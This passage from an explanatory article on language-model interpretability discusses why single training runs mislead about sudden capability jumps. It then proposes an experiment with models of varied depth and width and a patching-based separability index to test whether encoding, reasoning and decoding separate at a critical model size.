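Zhao and colleagues found similar groups of runs in a real language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. In each of 80 runs, they reset its last attention layer and output matrix to random values and trained it further on a mixture of exam questions and news. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, some runs learned to answer in the multiple-choice format and others scored close to zero. The 1.5-billion-parameter version learned the format every time. A researcher who trained each model only once could therefore have found either no difference between them or a large one.

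Single runs can easily turn a gradual trend into a jump. Take four sizes at which 10%, 30%, 70% and 90% of runs succeed. A researcher who trains one model of each size will see failures up to some size and only successes above it with a probability of 74%:

| Smallest size that succeeds | Probability |
|---|---|
| Second | 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.17 |
| Third | 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.40 |
| Fourth | 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.17 |

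Almost every comparison of Llama, Qwen or GPT-2 models has this weakness, because their developers published only one run of each size. Its seriousness depends on the measure. Across the 80 runs of the Qwen model, the training loss varied smoothly around a single value even though the exam scores split into groups, so a result averaged over ordinary text is probably more reliable than one from a single reasoning task. Barez and colleagues also cite work on Pythia in which most runs acquired abilities at similar points in training, with a few clear exceptions.

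Testing too few model sizes causes the same confusion. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) reports results consistent with a sudden transition, but notes that its range of models was too limited for a firm conclusion.

### Designing a better test

A test of Ng's proposal should begin with models that differ only in shape. For example, researchers could train models with 12, 24 and 48 layers at widths of 512, 1,024 and 2,048 on the same text. These nine models would range from 38 million to 2.4 billion parameters, excluding embeddings. A model with 12 layers and a width of 1,024 has 151 million parameters, exactly as many as one with 48 layers and a width of 512. If only the number of parameters matters, these two models should separate reasoning from encoding and decoding to the same degree.

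*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) applies part of this plan to a different question, how models learn who did what to whom in a sentence. It trains models from scratch at controlled sizes, uses a continuous score, and combines linear probes with neuron removal.

Ten runs per shape is a reasonable minimum, although a success rate of 50% would still have a standard error of 16 percentage points. The Pythia runs that Baherwani and colleagues used include ten for each of five model sizes, with 154 checkpoints per run, so a first version of the test wouldn't require new training.

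The questions should change one function at a time. In "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?", the researchers could:

- reword the question or translate it into French, which changes the encoding;
- replace "spins webs" with "makes honey", which changes the hidden step;
- ask for "8" instead of "eight", which changes the decoding.

No change would isolate one function perfectly, since the model also has to read "makes honey". The questions would have to be easy enough for small models, and the main comparison would include only questions that all the compared models answer correctly with similar confidence. A separate comparison could include runs of the same size that fail, to show whether separation is associated with correct answers.

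Next, the researchers would divide each model's layers into the same number of groups, say six, and patch one group at a time. For each function, they would work out what share of the total effect comes from each group. The overlap between two functions is the sum, over all groups, of the smaller of their two shares. A simple separability index is then

separability = 1 − average overlap of the three pairs of functions

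Here is an example with three groups:

| Function | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Reasoning | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Decoding | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Encoding and reasoning overlap by 0.1 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.3. Reasoning and decoding also overlap by 0.3, and encoding and decoding by 0.2. The average overlap is 0.27, so separability is 1 − 0.27 = 0.73. Separability would be 0 if all three functions depended equally on every group. Repeating the calculation with groups of neurons instead of groups of layers would test whether the functions use the same layers but different neurons.

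Noise would make the index too high, because two noisy profiles differ even if the true ones are identical. The researchers could measure this effect by splitting the questions for one function in half and comparing the two halves. If the two halves for encoding overlap by only 0.7, an overlap of 0.65 between encoding and reasoning is weak evidence for separate stages.

Researchers might also check whether the middle group of layers in a small model corresponds to the middle group in a large one. Cosine similarity can't do this, since it requires vectors of the same length. *Similarity of neural networks representations* (2026) recommends centred kernel alignment instead. This method measures how similar the representations of each pair of inputs are in a layer of one model, does the same for a layer of the other, and compares the two patterns, so the layers can have different widths.

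Researchers should fix all these choices, including the groups, questions and index, before looking at the results. Otherwise they could try many versions and report the one with the sharpest jump. If they need to search for the best layers, they should use one set of questions for the search and another for the final measurement.

If Ng's proposal is right, the index should stay low up to some size and then rise sharply between two neighbouring sizes, in most runs and at the same parameter count for deep and wide models. If the rise came at a particular number of layers instead, there would be a critical depth. If the index rose by a similar amount with every doubling in size, larger models would be more divided, but there would be no threshold. If the index rose only when models that fail the task were included, the apparent critical size would be the size at which models learn the task.

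The nine models would still cover only part of the relevant range. Ng lists a 14-billion-parameter model among those with circuits, so a critical size could lie anywhere up to 14 billion. Doubling the largest width to 4,096 would extend the grid to 9.7 billion parameters, but training ten models of that size would be expensive. Above a few billion parameters, researchers would probably have to rely on published models, with only a single run of each.
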